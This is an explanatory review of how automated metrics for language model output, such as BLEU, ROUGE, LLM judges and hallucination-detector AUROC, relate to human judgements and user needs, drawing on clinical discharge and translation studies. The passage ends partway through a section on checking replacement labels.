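# Do automated metrics for language model outputs measure what users need?

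## From a user's need to a number

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time predicting what could come next. Its output is the text it returns in response to a request, such as a translation, a summary, a few lines of code, or a reply in a conversation. The same request can produce different outputs because the program draws each piece from a range of likely ones.

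The people who build, use or are affected by a language model system want different things from it. Developers build and test it. End users read its output or act on it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, also count indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but are affected by it. They give the example of a patient whose physician uses a model to help take clinical notes.

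Developers want numbers so that they can compare systems. A metric is a rule that turns an output into a number. Many metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a stored answer, usually written by a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems with an exact-match metric, which gives a point if the model's answer equals the stored one and nothing otherwise. The problems stand in for a wider ability that nobody can observe directly, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and do not really care how it does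 on any particular mathematics benchmark.

### The chain, in one hospital

Every metric rests on a chain of six links, starting with a user's need. A developer names a property of the output that would meet the need (the target property), picks something easier to measure that should correlate with it (the proxy), and writes a scoring rule that turns the proxy into a number for each output. The numbers are averaged, and someone uses the average to make a decision.

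A hospital might want a model to draft discharge instructions, the pages a patient takes home. The patient needs to know which tablets to take, which to stop, and which symptoms mean they should call the doctor. The clinician who signs the instructions needs to be able to check the draft in less time than it would take to write one. If the hospital chooses "correct and complete" as its target property, it has already left out whether the patient can understand the instructions. A patient who reads little English may get nothing from even a correct and complete page.

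Checking correctness takes an expert, so the usual proxy is resemblance to what a physician wrote for the same patient. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) gave two models the clinical notes from 200 hospital admissions and asked each to write a discharge summary for every admission. A third model then split the physicians' summaries and the generated ones into single facts and looked for each fact in the notes. Only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had support there. The rest may well be right, because a physician knows what the patient said that morning and what the team decided about follow-up, but a model given only the notes would have had to guess them. A low resemblance score can therefore mean that the model overlooked something in the notes or that it left out something it couldn't have known.

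The standard word-overlap metrics do not distinguish between these cases. For the general-purpose model, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.49 with agreement on the unsupported facts and 0.10 with agreement on the supported ones (1 would mean both measures ranked the admissions in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation). For BLEU-4 the correlations were 0.43 and 0.04, and the medical model showed the same pattern. On this evidence, a higher ROUGE-L is a poor guide to how well a model used the record. The results come from one hospital database and an automated fact-checker, though clinicians who reviewed the checker's work largely agreed with it.

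The scoring rule can miss more of what the user needs. Suppose the reference reads "Stop taking warfarin until your clinic visit" and the output reads "Keep taking warfarin until your clinic visit". Six of the seven words match, but a patient who follows the output keeps taking a blood thinner that the physician wanted to stop. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an engineer on a healthcare speech product makes the same point: "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

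The next step is to average the scores. In the 2024 "Discharge Me!" competition, teams built models to write two sections of the discharge summary, including the patient's instructions. *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (2024), one team's paper, describes the official score as the mean of each metric over all test samples, averaged over the two sections and then over the metrics. A dangerous error in one patient's instructions barely changes such a score, but the choice of metrics can change it considerably. Another team's paper, *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024), compares two models that were given only radiology reports. Each model won on four of the eight metrics, and the plain average put one ahead by 20.34 to 19.10. Without METEOR and MEDCON, the two metrics with the widest gaps, the other model leads by about 17.5 to 17.4.

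The last step is to decide what score is good enough. A hospital cannot tell from a score of 20.34 alone whether a model is fit to put in front of a patient. Van der Maden and colleagues treat setting this threshold as a separate choice from what to measure and how, and one that involves a judgement about acceptable performance. A hospital that simply takes the top-scoring model has not decided whether its performance is acceptable.

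Despite these losses, *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) reports that the clinicians' overall ranking of the systems in that competition matched the automatic ranking exactly. This supports using the metrics at least to rank systems, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it seems. Three clinicians rated 25 samples, nobody tracked how patients fared after going home, and most of the clinicians agreed poorly with one another. Part of their task was also to compare the output with the same reference the metrics used.

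### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they cannot observe a personality trait, only answers to a questionnaire. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues apply the term to benchmarks, where a score has construct validity to the degree that it is evidence for claims about the thing it stands for. Part of the case for construct validity is an argument that the test looks like a sensible measure, covers everything important, and resembles the real setting. A set of discharge summaries with no elderly patients on ten medicines would not cover everything important, however well the metric worked.

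A metric has criterion validity if data show that its scores agree with an outcome that matters in its own right. In the hospital, that would mean finding out whether patients with higher-scoring instructions take the right tablets more often or return to the emergency department less. A metric can look reasonable without any evidence of this kind. Most studies use only an intermediate test, correlation with human ratings.

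None of these worries is new. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorts their complaints into 22 recurring concerns. These include whether gains on a metric bring any practical benefit and the habitual use of metrics with known weaknesses.

### Why the convenient metric wins

Developers use automated metrics partly out of habit, but they also have a good reason. Someone adjusting a model makes many small changes and wants to know after each one whether the output got better or worse. A clinician who spent five minutes on each of 250 discharge summaries would need about 21 hours to check a single change. A script can do it in minutes, give the same result each time, and run a thousand times a day if there is enough computing power. The DeepLearning.AI essay *we iterate on models we can iterate on evals too* describes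 teams that instead read through dozens of chatbot replies at every update. It advises starting with something crude, perhaps five examples and an unpolished metric, and improving the metric along with the product. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that automated tests catch problems before users do. Teams without good tests tend to find failures only in the live product, where fixing one fault causes another. A metric can help catch these failures even if it measures the user's need poorly, as long as it changes when something breaks.

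Automated metrics also make it easier to compare results. Most benchmarks are public, as Kearns notes, so anyone can rerun them and check a result. Many older datasets have a single reference per item, and measuring word overlap is a quick way to use it. A researcher who wants to compare a new system with one from 2021 more or less has to report the metric used then. In an earlier survey of mostly academic practitioners, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, 77% ran evaluations mainly to report results in papers. Inside companies, a single figure is also easy to share. One data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues chose the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error rate, so that coworkers would have "one number that can be understood", even if they did not know what an F1 score was.

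*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) offers a way to judge how far this case generalizes. Mark Ackerman, a researcher on computer-supported work, used the term "socio-technical gap" for the distance between what people need in a particular setting and what a technical system can do. Liao and Xiao argue that evaluation should estimate the size of this gap for a given use. They rate evaluation methods on how closely the test resembles the real situation and on how closely the measurement reflects what people in that situation need.

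Liao and Xiao give the example of a model that summarises old emails and chats to help the user write the next message. The user needs the important points, in a form that is easy to follow and helps with the reply. A standard summarisation benchmark might compare the output with the preview sentence a journalist wrote for a news article, which puts it low on both scales. A field study with real users is high on both but costs far more. Liao and Xiao call automatic metrics a "low-cost compromise" and accept them early in development, to weed out weak candidates, or in a first academic paper on a new algorithm. They think it is irresponsible for an organisation to rely on these metrics alone when making a system widely available. They also want the cheap methods checked against the expensive ones, starting with field studies. Their position paper leaves open how to weigh cost against realism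 in a given case. Still, the line they draw seems right, because the developer's argument holds for routine small changes to a model but is weak for a decision like the hospital's purchase.

### What researchers and product teams do

Two large reviews show how fully researchers explain the steps from a user's need to a number. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG is natural language generation), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to extract each paper's evaluation methods, then analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-writing tasks, excluding code and mathematics. About 95% of these papers used automatic metrics. Over the period, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using LLM judges, language models prompted to grade another model's output,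 rose from under 1% to 46%. People who labelled 110 of the papers by hand agreed with the automated labels between 75% and 95% of the time, depending on the question, so the percentages are approximate, but the rise in LLM judges is far too large for labelling errors to explain.

In a regression that accounts for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, which suggests that the judges have not pushed people out. The task mattered more, with translation and question-answering papers about half as likely as others to involve people. Still, only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge compared its verdicts with human ones.

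In a small sample of 50 papers, two annotators checked 183 mentions of a metric for any statement of what the metric was supposed to measure. They agreed that there was one in 21% of cases. The figure was 12% for BLEU, which more than four in five translation papers still use. Among the papers that did name a quality for BLEU, one named coherence, another relevance and a third retention of content. Many of the papers in the sample have a proxy and a scoring rule but no stated target property.

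Benchmark makers do better on definitions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, from six leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered something on which the field has no settled view, such as harmlessness. Exact match was used at least in part by 81.3%, and human ratings by 13.0%. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 23 benchmarks compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, such as a medical exam score with the model's performance in support of working doctors. The review's figure for such comparisons is 31.2%, but its codebook shows that this includes 119 benchmarks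 the reviewers counted as realistic in themselves. The 23 come closest to a test of criterion validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so practice there could be better or worse.

People who have to make a model work for a particular purpose quickly notice the missing links. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them PhD students, who use language models for open-ended tasks. About 61% said they often start with automatic metrics. One complained that such metrics don't "apply to our problem". Another, who needed empathetic replies, could measure coherence but did not know how to measure an empathetic reaction. Most fell back on reading outputs in a notebook or a text file until the outputs seemed good enough. The exceptions fit the developer's case rather well. One participant, who was improving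 a model's general accuracy, found standard benchmarks sufficient. Another, who was working on hallucinations, spot-checked the automatic metric, thought it looked fine and moved on.

Van der Maden and colleagues heard much the same from 19 people who build products on existing models, in fields from law to car voice systems. Thirteen had tried automated tests, and several consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None ran the big benchmark suites on the finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the job at hand. Fifteen relied on domain experts and seventeen on feedback from users. Even with good data, teams often could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. These samples are small, so they show what problems practitioners run into but not how often. One researcher on a car voice interface described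 test sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The person in the driver's seat was delighted, saying "It just did what I wanted," but the technical staff called it a bug.

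## How a metric is checked against people

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements or outcomes. Usually, a researcher collects outputs, normally from several systems given the same inputs, and people rate them, say from 1 to 5 for how well a summary covers an article. The researcher then scores the same outputs with the metric and calculates how closely the two sets of scores agree. A developer choosing a metric often has little else to go on. This figure depends on which outputs the researcher collected and who rated them, as well as on the metric.

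### Four ways to express agreement

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the relationship between metric scores and human ratings fits a straight line. It runs from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If people rate three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and the metric gives them 10, 20 and 90, r is 0.92 rather than 1, because the last score is too high for the three points to form a straight line.

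Kendall's tau depends only on the order, not on the size of the gaps, so it is a perfect 1 for those three summaries. It is the number of pairs of outputs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four summaries make six pairs, and a metric that orders five of them correctly has a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, which for the same four summaries is five out of six, or 83%. Guessing gives about 50%. If there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 55% corresponds to a tau of only 0.10.

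Cohen's kappa is for labels such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and it corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a metric and a clinician each accept 90% of summaries, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.17. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the benchmark's labels on 84.9% of items, but its kappa was 0.51.

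### Ranking systems and grading single answers

Researchers can compare a metric's scores with people's ratings at the system level, using each system's average, or at the segment level, using individual outputs. A metric can do well at the system level and be nearly useless at the segment level, because its errors on individual outputs partly cancel out in an average.

Suppose that system A's translations are always 3 points better than system B's on a 100-point scale, and that the metric's score for each translation is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the metric will score A's translation higher about 54% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, it will put A ahead more than 99.9% of the time. Such a metric is useful to a developer comparing two versions of a system, but not to an end user deciding whether to rely on a particular translation.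 Averaging also reduces only random errors, so a metric that overrates long answers will still overrate them when its scores are averaged over 1,000 sentences.

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) tested metrics at segment level by checking whether a metric's score for a machine-translated sentence predicted a program's success at a task using that sentence. The researchers used three tasks, including question answering. Every metric they tried had a negligible correlation with success. The result does not apply directly to human readers, because a program may fail on a word that would not trouble a person, but it suggests that these scores may be a poor way to filter individual translations.

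A metric can also correlate with human ratings of single answers but fail to distinguish between systems. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of a system that looks up documents before answering, describes a hypothetical metric that measures only how easy the question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with human ratings, but it would give every system the same score. The study included only one system, and according to the paper, one of its best-correlated metrics may partly measure question difficulty. Comparing different answers to the same question avoids this problem.

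### When every output is good

Correlation also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose a metric's score follows true quality, plus some random error. If the outputs range from dreadful to excellent, the differences in quality swamp the error and the correlation is high. If all the outputs are good, the error is as large as before, but there are only small differences in quality for the metric to pick up. Let r be the correlation on the wide range of outputs, and let u be the standard deviation of quality in the narrow range divided by that in the wide range. The correlation on the narrow range is then

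r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, this is 0.2/√0.40, or about 0.32. The correlation now looks weak instead of strong, even though the metric and the size of its errors haven't changed.

Psychologists call this range restriction. It arises, for example, when a university tests how well its entrance exam predicts grades but has grades only for the applicants it admitted. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula in reverse, as a standard correction from the narrow range to the wide one. The formula assumes a straight-line relation and errors that are equally large at every level of quality.

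A February 2026 study by Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, provides real translations on which to try the formula. Three commercial models each translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half the passages came from an explanatory work with two modern English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations, without knowing which model had produced it, and discussed their differences until they agreed. Each translation started at 100 points and lost points according to the number and severity of its errors.

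The translations of the explanatory text were nearly all good, with a mean score of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The recipe translations had a mean of 79.9 and a standard deviation of 26.2. BERTScore, which compares words by their approximate meaning, had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' scores on the recipes, but none of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the experts' scores on the explanatory text. Here u is 4.8/26.2, or 0.18, and the table compares the formula's predictions with the results.

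| Metric | Recipes (mixed quality) | Explanatory text, predicted | Explanatory text, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| COMET | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| chrF++ | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Range restriction accounts for most of the drop in correlation. BERTScore did somewhat worse than predicted, but the sample is small. Even 30 fully independent translations would be compatible with any correlation from about −0.44 to 0.27, and these 30 come from only ten passages. The formula also fits this case poorly, because it describes a narrow slice of a single collection and these are two different texts. BERTScore could use the better of two references for one text but had only one for the other. The recipe scores are also unevenly spread. All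 three models badly mistranslated two passages full of rare drug names, which raises the correlation. BERTScore's rank correlation on the recipes is 0.71.

A high correlation with human ratings across outputs of mixed quality is little help in choosing between several good systems, because their quality falls within a narrow range. Scores can also mislead about single passages. ChatGPT's translation of one recipe passage had 13 critical errors, and the experts gave it 0. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, gave it 73.3, only 4 points below its average of 77.3 for recipe passages that were translated reasonably well. BLEU gave 13.8 out of 100 to a translation that the experts rated 97.9.

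### A few very bad systems

Outliers can have the same effect at system level. WMT, a yearly machine translation conference and competition, tests metrics by correlating their scores with human ratings, typically over 10 to 15 systems per language pair. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the 2019 results without the systems whose human ratings lay far from the rest. Across all 22 English–German systems, YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92. Without the two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. The metric had given one terrible system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality. For English–Kazakh, removing two of the 11 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

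An outlier can also hide agreement between a metric and people. On Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation went from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues left out one system. They recommend removing outliers before calculating a Pearson correlation, but they warn against reporting only the resulting figure, because removing a bad system that the metric scored highly conceals a real error. They also found that correlations over four systems were close to meaningless. On German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1.

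These translation systems date from 2019, and both systems and metrics have changed a good deal since. But any small set of systems has the same statistical problem, which a scatter plot usually reveals.

### Raters disagree

Human ratings contain errors too, and no metric can predict random errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the resulting limit for essay grading. Each rater's score is a true score, the average that a large population of raters would give, plus random error. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from the true score. Even a metric that reproduced every true score exactly could correlate with the ratings only up to the square root of their reliability.

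If half the variance in one rater's scores is error, a metric's correlation with those scores can be at most √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging two such raters increases the reliability to 0.67 and the limit to 0.82, but the raters' correlation with each other is only 0.5. A metric can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other and still fall well short of that limit. In one of Uto's simulations, two noisy raters had a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, of 0.68 with each other, while a perfect scoring model reached 0.89 against their average.

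A November 2026 paper, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), suggests how noisy real ratings can be. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, with three translations of each source text. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to make a gold standard. The annotators' average pairwise accuracy, which is how often an annotator's scores put two translations in the same order as the gold standard, was 54.7%. If there were no ties, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.09. The paper notes that this comparison may even favour the annotators, because the gold standard was built from their own scores.

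The team was validating its own metric, TransRubric, an LLM judge that scores with a rubric. The team also uses TransRubric to compare its translation models with competitors'. TransRubric's accuracy was 59.9%, higher than seven of the ten annotators'. This is some evidence that it can stand in for a single annotator on this task, but annotators this noisy are easy to match. The team also calls TransRubric far more consistent than people, because its scores varied by only 3.31 points over ten runs. However, that compares repeated runs of the same two models with single ratings from ten different people, some of whom are presumably stricter than others. A fairer test would have each annotator score the same translation several times.

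Overall agreement figures also hide which items raters disagree on. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reexamined three benchmarks for judging software engineering work. On code summaries, agreement among the three raters looked good, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for any number of raters) between 0.50 and 0.75. Yet all three raters gave the same score to only 30% to 64% of the items, depending on the criterion. On the most disputed items, agreement was near zero or below, partly because the researchers had sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. The low agreement still matters for meta-evaluation, because those items have hardly any shared human verdict for a metric to match.

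Uto's calculation treats all disagreement as error. But people sometimes disagree because they want different things from a text, in which case a metric that perfectly predicts their average rating may suit none of them.

### Raters may not be the users

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests that they had not clicked at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The two groups seem to have been rating different things. A paper that used only one of the groups could therefore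 have reported either decent agreement with humans or almost none, depending on whether it chose the experts or the crowdworkers.

Expertise makes a similar difference in translation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked people with different levels of training to mark errors in pairs of Russian translations of the same English text. The errors marked by a professional linguist favoured the same translation as those marked by two other professionals 75.3% of the time. The figure was 65% to 68% for Russian speakers with excellent English but no training in translation, and 42.7% for the annotators from the official WMT evaluation. The WMT annotators had followed different instructions and marked only about an eighth of the errors that the professionals found, so many of their pairs may have ended in ties.

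The right raters depend on the property being judged, so experts are not always the best choice. A professional linguist will mark an awkward phrase that most readers would not notice or mind. A patient usually cannot tell whether the dose in a set of discharge instructions is right, but is the best judge of whether the instructions make sense. The raters in the "Discharge Me!" competition were clinicians, who are much better suited to judging correctness than clarity. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

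### How large a difference people notice

A developer also needs to know whether a gain of, say, one point would matter to anyone. BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference, has the longest record of being checked against human ratings. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues found that gains of one to two BLEU points, the size most papers reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time.

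The organisers of WMT's 2024 metrics competition estimated how large the gap between two translation systems' metric scores must be to predict a significant difference in human ratings. Professional translators had marked the errors in each system's output. For every pair of systems, the organisers tested whether the error scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve that gives the chance of a significant difference for each gap in metric score. An 80% chance required a gap of 5.4 BLEU points for English–German, 11 for English–Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese. Many researchers had assumed that 2 BLEU points was a noticeable improvement. For COMET-22, whose scores normally lie between 0 and 1, the thresholds varied much less across language pairs, from 0.017 to 0.021.

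A gap of 0.89 to 0.97 BLEU points was enough for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. A one-point gain in BLEU can therefore be reliable but too small for translators to detect.

The BLEU thresholds are rough. When the organisers left out one system at a time and refitted the curve, the curve's precision for English–Spanish ranged from 0% to 100%. The thresholds also depend on the size of the test, because a smaller difference in quality would have been significant if more sentences had been rated. They describe what professionals find when they search a whole test set for errors. An ordinary reader with a single translation would probably need a larger difference to notice anything.

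### Reliability and validity

*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) organises these problems in MetricEval, a framework borrowed from educational and psychological testing. A metric is reliable if its scores contain little random error. It can be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always show five kilos too much.

MetricEval divides reliability into stability and consistency. A stable metric gives the same output the same score each time it is run. Word-overlap metrics always do this, but an LLM judge may not. A consistent metric gives similar results on different parts of a test set. Xiao and colleagues use the spread of scores across systems to estimate how much error inconsistency adds to a score. In their summarisation data, METEOR's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a consistency of 0.966, so the expected error is 0.38 × √(1 −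 0.966), or about 0.07. They conclude that a difference of less than 0.07 between two systems is of limited interest. This threshold is lenient because both systems' scores contain error. If the two errors are independent, the expected error in the difference is about 0.10.

Reliability also limits how much agreement a study can find. The correlation between a metric and human ratings can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If reliability is 0.8 for the metric and 0.5 for the ratings, the limit is about 0.63.

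MetricEval covers two kinds of validity: concurrent validity, which is agreement with an already validated measure such as expert ratings, and construct validity. One test of construct validity is whether a metric for coherence agrees more with other measures of coherence than with measures of something else. Xiao and colleagues tried this on G-Eval, an LLM judge with a separate prompt for each quality, using summaries from 17 systems. The GPT-4 version of the coherence score had a tau of 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. With 17 systems, a difference of 0.10 amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems, so the ordering could be chance. Still, the results give no sign that the score measures coherence in particular. The experts' ratings of coherence and relevance were also so closely related that the experts may have been rating much the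 same thing under two names, and a metric trained or tested on those ratings would have the same problem.

MetricEval does not cover predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts how well a model will do in actual use. Xiao and colleagues ask other researchers to add it and to build datasets of models' real-world performance for testing it.

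## Word overlap with a reference answer

The simplest automated metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, which doesn't require a trained model. Most of their faults follow from this counting rule.

### Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE

Exact match gives a point only if the output is the same as the reference, but most versions ignore capital letters and punctuation, so "Paris." still matches "paris". It works well for questions with one short answer, such as a name, a year or the result of a sum.

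Good translations rarely match a reference word for word, so translation needs a metric that gives partial credit. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed one as a cheap substitute for human evaluations, which could take months and required labour that could not be reused.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. This share is the precision, pₙ. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Without that cap, an output that repeated the word "the" ten times would have a perfect p₁ against almost any English sentence. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) writes the full formula as

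BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference, because a system could otherwise get high precision by writing only a few words that are likely to match. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then BP = e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter, and 1 otherwise. BLEU pools its counts over a whole document or test set, and each sentence can have several references. BLEU is therefore meant for comparing translation systems, though it can also score a single sentence.

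With summaries, the bigger worry is that the output leaves out something important. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics that compare a summary with ideal summaries written by people. The R stands for "recall-oriented", and recall is the share of the reference that the output covers. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, precision is L/c and recall is L/r. Many researchers report F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low. For ROUGE-L it works out as

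F1 = 2L / (c + r)

Nothing in these formulas distinguishes a word that changes the meaning of a sentence from one that doesn't.

### One instruction, two answers

Suppose a patient asks about painkillers after an operation, and the reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen for seven days after surgery". One model answers "Take ibuprofen for seven days after surgery". Another answers "Avoid ibuprofen for the first week following your operation". The second answer is right, and the first tells the patient to do the opposite of what the reference says.

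The reference has nine words. The dangerous answer has seven, all of which appear in the reference in the same order, so its precision is 7/7, its recall is 7/9 and its F1 is 14/16, or 0.875. The safe answer has nine words, but only "ibuprofen" and "for" appear in the reference, so its F1 is 4/18, or 0.22.

| Metric | "Take ibuprofen for seven days…" (dangerous) | "Avoid ibuprofen for the first week…" (safe) |
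|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.86 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0 |

The dangerous answer scores perfectly on all four BLEU precisions. It loses points only because it omits "do not", which makes it two words shorter than the reference. The safe answer gets 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

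Researchers often set a threshold that an answer's score must reach to pass. A common threshold, a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.3, passes the dangerous answer and fails the safe one. No threshold can do the reverse, because the dangerous answer scores higher. If the developer adds a second reference, "Avoid ibuprofen for a week after your operation", and counts the better of the two matches, the safe answer rises to 0.71, but the dangerous answer still scores 0.875 against the first reference. Adding references helps more correct answers score well, but it doesn't lower the score of a wrong answer that closely resembles one of them.

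This example is built to make the metric fail. How often such failures happen and whether they change any conclusions depends on the answers that real models give.

### Re-scoring the hallucination detectors

The best evidence comes from research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements in a model's output. A hallucination detector scores each answer, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The detector has to work without the correct answer, because nobody has it in real use. One detector, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Another, perplexity, measures how improbable the words in an answer were according to the model that wrote it.

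The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses it as the main metric. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

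To calculate AUROC, researchers first have to label thousands of answers as right or wrong. Many used ROUGE-L, a metric designed for summaries, to decide which answers counted as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of using labels from another source.

The researchers put questions from three datasets to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, which people had typed into Google, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice. The ROUGE label was "wrong" if the answer's ROUGE-L F1 was below 0.3. For the other label, GPT-4o mini judged whether the answer was correct, given the question and the reference. Refusals counted as wrong. The detectors' scores stayed the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the labels.

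The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no example answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are detectors that use the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. The last row shows a deliberately crude detector that treats longer answers as more likely to be wrong.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
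|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every real detector on both models. The best real detector is eRank for Llama, narrowly, and Eigenscore for Mistral. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy comes first on both models. If the judge's labels are closer to the truth, a developer who chose a detector from the ROUGE results would have picked the wrong one for both models.

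The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is calculated relative to the final score. It refers to perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the starting score. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The paper's conclusion also describes steep drops across all methods, but 8 of the 36 scores for real detectors in its tables went up. For Llama, length-normalised entropy rose on all three datasets.

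### Are the new labels better?

The replacement labels come from a language model, and LLM judges have biases of their own. Janiak and colleagues therefore had three people check 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The annotators agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.80).

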